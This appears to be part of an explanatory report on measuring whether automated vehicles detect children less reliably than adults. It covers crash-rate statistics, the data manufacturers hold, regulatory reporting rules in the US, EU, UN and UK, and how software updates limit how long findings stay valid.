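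If a fleet has had no events of a given kind on the road, the upper limit on their rate is about three divided by the distance driven. A fleet that covers three million miles without hitting a child could still have a true rate of about one such collision per million miles.

That limit applies to the fleet's overall mix of roads and conditions. If only 2% of the miles were on unlit roads at night, the fleet drove 60,000 miles in those conditions, and the limit for them is one collision per 20,000 miles.

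### What does a crash study need?

If the track tests find a gap, the researchers should look for it in crash records. To calculate crash rates, they need to know how far people drove with the system switched on, broken down by software version, lighting, weather and type of road. Even that may not be enough for crashes involving children, because cars meet more children per mile near a school than on a motorway. The best measure of exposure would be how often cars met a child in or near their path.

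Without such figures, researchers can compare cars that have the system with similar cars that don't, as Cicchino did. In this invented example, the two groups have the same number of cars.

| Cars | Adults hit | Children hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 200 | 50 |
| With the system | 140 | 45 |

The system appears to prevent 30% of collisions with adults but only 10% of those with children. Comparing the two percentages doesn't require mileage data, as long as both groups of cars meet children and adults in the same proportions.

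However, chance could easily explain a difference this large in 435 collisions. A study would need about 3,000 collisions, about 640 of them with children, to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. The PARTS dataset of 7,447 crashes is large enough overall, but it may not include enough collisions with children.

### Who has better evidence?

Manufacturers hold, or could collect, most of the evidence that would answer the question more directly.

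| Evidence | What it can show | Who has it | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal detection logs | When the software detected a person, and how confidently | Manufacturer | Trade secrets, privacy, storage |
| Software running without control of the car | What a new version would have done in real traffic | Manufacturer | Computing power, no view of what would have happened next |
| Near-miss records | Dangerous errors that did not end in a crash | Manufacturer or fleet operator | No agreed definition, cost of reporting |
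| Independent access | Whether the software passes tests its maker did not design | Outsiders, if the manufacturer or a regulator grants it | Confidentiality, security |

A log of detections could show directly whether a car detects children later than adults, but it has no entry for a child the software never detected. To calculate a miss rate, people have to mark the pedestrians in the raw video, ideally without seeing what the software detected. NHTSA's July 2026 letter asks Tesla for crash videos both with and without annotations, and for images of the path the software planned. These would help investigators distinguish a missed detection from a bad plan, though only in crashes.

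A manufacturer can run a new version of its driving software in the background, without letting it control the car, while a human or an older version drives. If the driver brakes for a man in a dark coat and the new version would have continued, the car can save the recording for review. Over millions of miles, this could show how often the software disagrees with drivers about children and about adults. It doesn't reveal cases where both the driver and the software missed someone. Like replay tests, it also can't show whether the car would have stopped in time.

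Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a pattern sooner, but cars may not record them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that an event data recorder starts only after a trigger such as an airbag activation. Another recorder, designed for automated driving, is always on, but they warn that even the two together may not store enough about near misses with pedestrians and cyclists. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes choosing data to cover near misses and emergency manoeuvres as a challenge.

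Independent researchers with access to a car's detector could test whether it makes the same errors as a public one by running both on the same images. Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose that a trusted third party examine the software in confidence. They also warn that manufacturers could optimise their software to pass such audits, so the auditors should use some images and dummies that the company hasn't seen.

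Manufacturers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Videos show people's faces, homes and journeys. Training data and confidence thresholds are valuable to competitors. Access to the software also helps attackers, because a pattern designed using the car's own detector is more likely to fool it than one designed using a public model.

These are reasons not to publish the network or the videos, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold summary results. A table of miss rates by pedestrian height, distance and lighting would reveal little about how the software works. Companies may also worry, for example, about lawsuits or about unfair comparisons between vehicles that drive in different places. A common test could make those comparisons fairer.

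In the United States, a regulator can demand data that researchers can't. NHTSA's letter warns that if Tesla doesn't answer fully, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Tesla can request confidential treatment by filing a complete version of its answer and a redacted public one. The agency may therefore learn why a car failed, but outsiders may not be able to check its conclusion.

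### What do standards and laws require?

Safety standards mostly regulate how developers show that a vehicle is safe. ISO 21448 calls for developers to search for triggering conditions and to keep monitoring vehicles in use. UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Neither standard sets a maximum rate at which a vehicle may fail to detect children.

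The U.S. federal rule on pedestrian braking will require cars to avoid pedestrians in several track scenarios, but NHTSA has proposed delaying its start until 2031. NHTSA reports that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The government is still developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

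The crash-reporting order doesn't supply the exposure data described above. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that isn't designed for like-for-like comparisons between technologies. NHTSA declined to add total fleet mileage or near misses to the order, partly because of the burden on companies, but it can request mileage in an investigation. It expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, and plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

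The order now covers fewer crashes involving driver assistance. Companies no longer have to report one just because the car was towed, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

The EU requires more reporting for driverless vehicles. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of collisions that cause an injury needing medical assistance, set off an airbag or cause damage above a certain threshold. They must also submit a yearly report with events per hour or kilometre driven. Authorities can ask for the supporting data.

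These reports contain the rates that the American order lacks, but an average over all kilometres could still hide a problem with detecting children or perceiving things on unlit roads. The regulation's definitions cover emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision, but its list of reportable events has no separate entry for them. The reports go to authorities, and the reporting rules don't require anyone to publish them.

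Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that newer European rules cover a range of conditions and let regulators retest vehicles already on the market, so a regulator could run the two-dummy test itself. Manufacturers that use simulation must show how well it matches reality, and authorities may check the simulation with physical tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests for cars that park themselves. One test places "the smallest relevant object" in the car's path, the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies that size, so the test doesn't show how the car responds to a child smaller than that. The regulation separately requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path.

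UN Regulation 171 sets minimum safety requirements for driver assistance systems that help to steer and control speed. The EU applies it only to cars that have such a system, according to an act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved global rules for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible tests, monitoring after deployment and a data recorder. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

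Draft UN Regulation 185 can't enter into force before late January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The United States takes part through a separate agreement. It can adopt all or part of the parallel global regulation, or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

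The new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This lets regulators consider failures that no standard test covers, but it may make manufacturers' results harder to compare. Draft guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs would make recorder data retrievable through a publicly standardized interface, which could help independent investigators.

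UN working groups also plan night tests of pedestrian emergency braking. The requirements would enter into force in September 2028, with a transition period until 2030 or 2031 (timetable from GlobalAutoRegs).

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It lets ministers require companies to share safety data and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. Much of the detail depends on further regulations. In 2025, the government set a target of implementing the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

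### How long does a finding last?

A test result applies to the software version tested. Suppose a fleet drives three million miles without hitting a child but receives a new version every 500,000 miles. If any update could have changed how well the cars detect children, only the last 500,000 miles are direct evidence about the current version. The upper limit on the rate of collisions with children then rises from one per million miles to six per million.

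Larger fleets can collect evidence faster. If each robotaxi drives 150 miles a day, a fleet of 3,000 covers three million miles in a week, while a fleet of 50 needs more than a year. Outside researchers with one rented car may not finish their analysis before the next software update.

Findings about hardware tend to stay valid longer than findings about software, because a software update can't install an infrared filter or increase the number of pixels a camera records, though it may let the software use more of them. A single update could make a finding outdated if it depends on a confidence threshold.

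Researchers need to know which software version a vehicle was running. The EU requires an identification number for the software relevant to a driverless vehicle's approval. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the software and firmware versions in each crash, and for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each relevant update. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend repeating security audits after significant updates, and it makes sense to repeat tests with dummies then too.

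A repeat test can be short if it only has to show an improvement. If a car failed 30% of the time before an update, ten runs without a failure are good evidence that it got better, because the old version would do that only about 3% of the time. But the new version could still fail in up to 26% of runs. If the researchers keep a second car on the old version, they can test both on the same night, so they don't mistake the effect of a change in the weather for an effect of the update.
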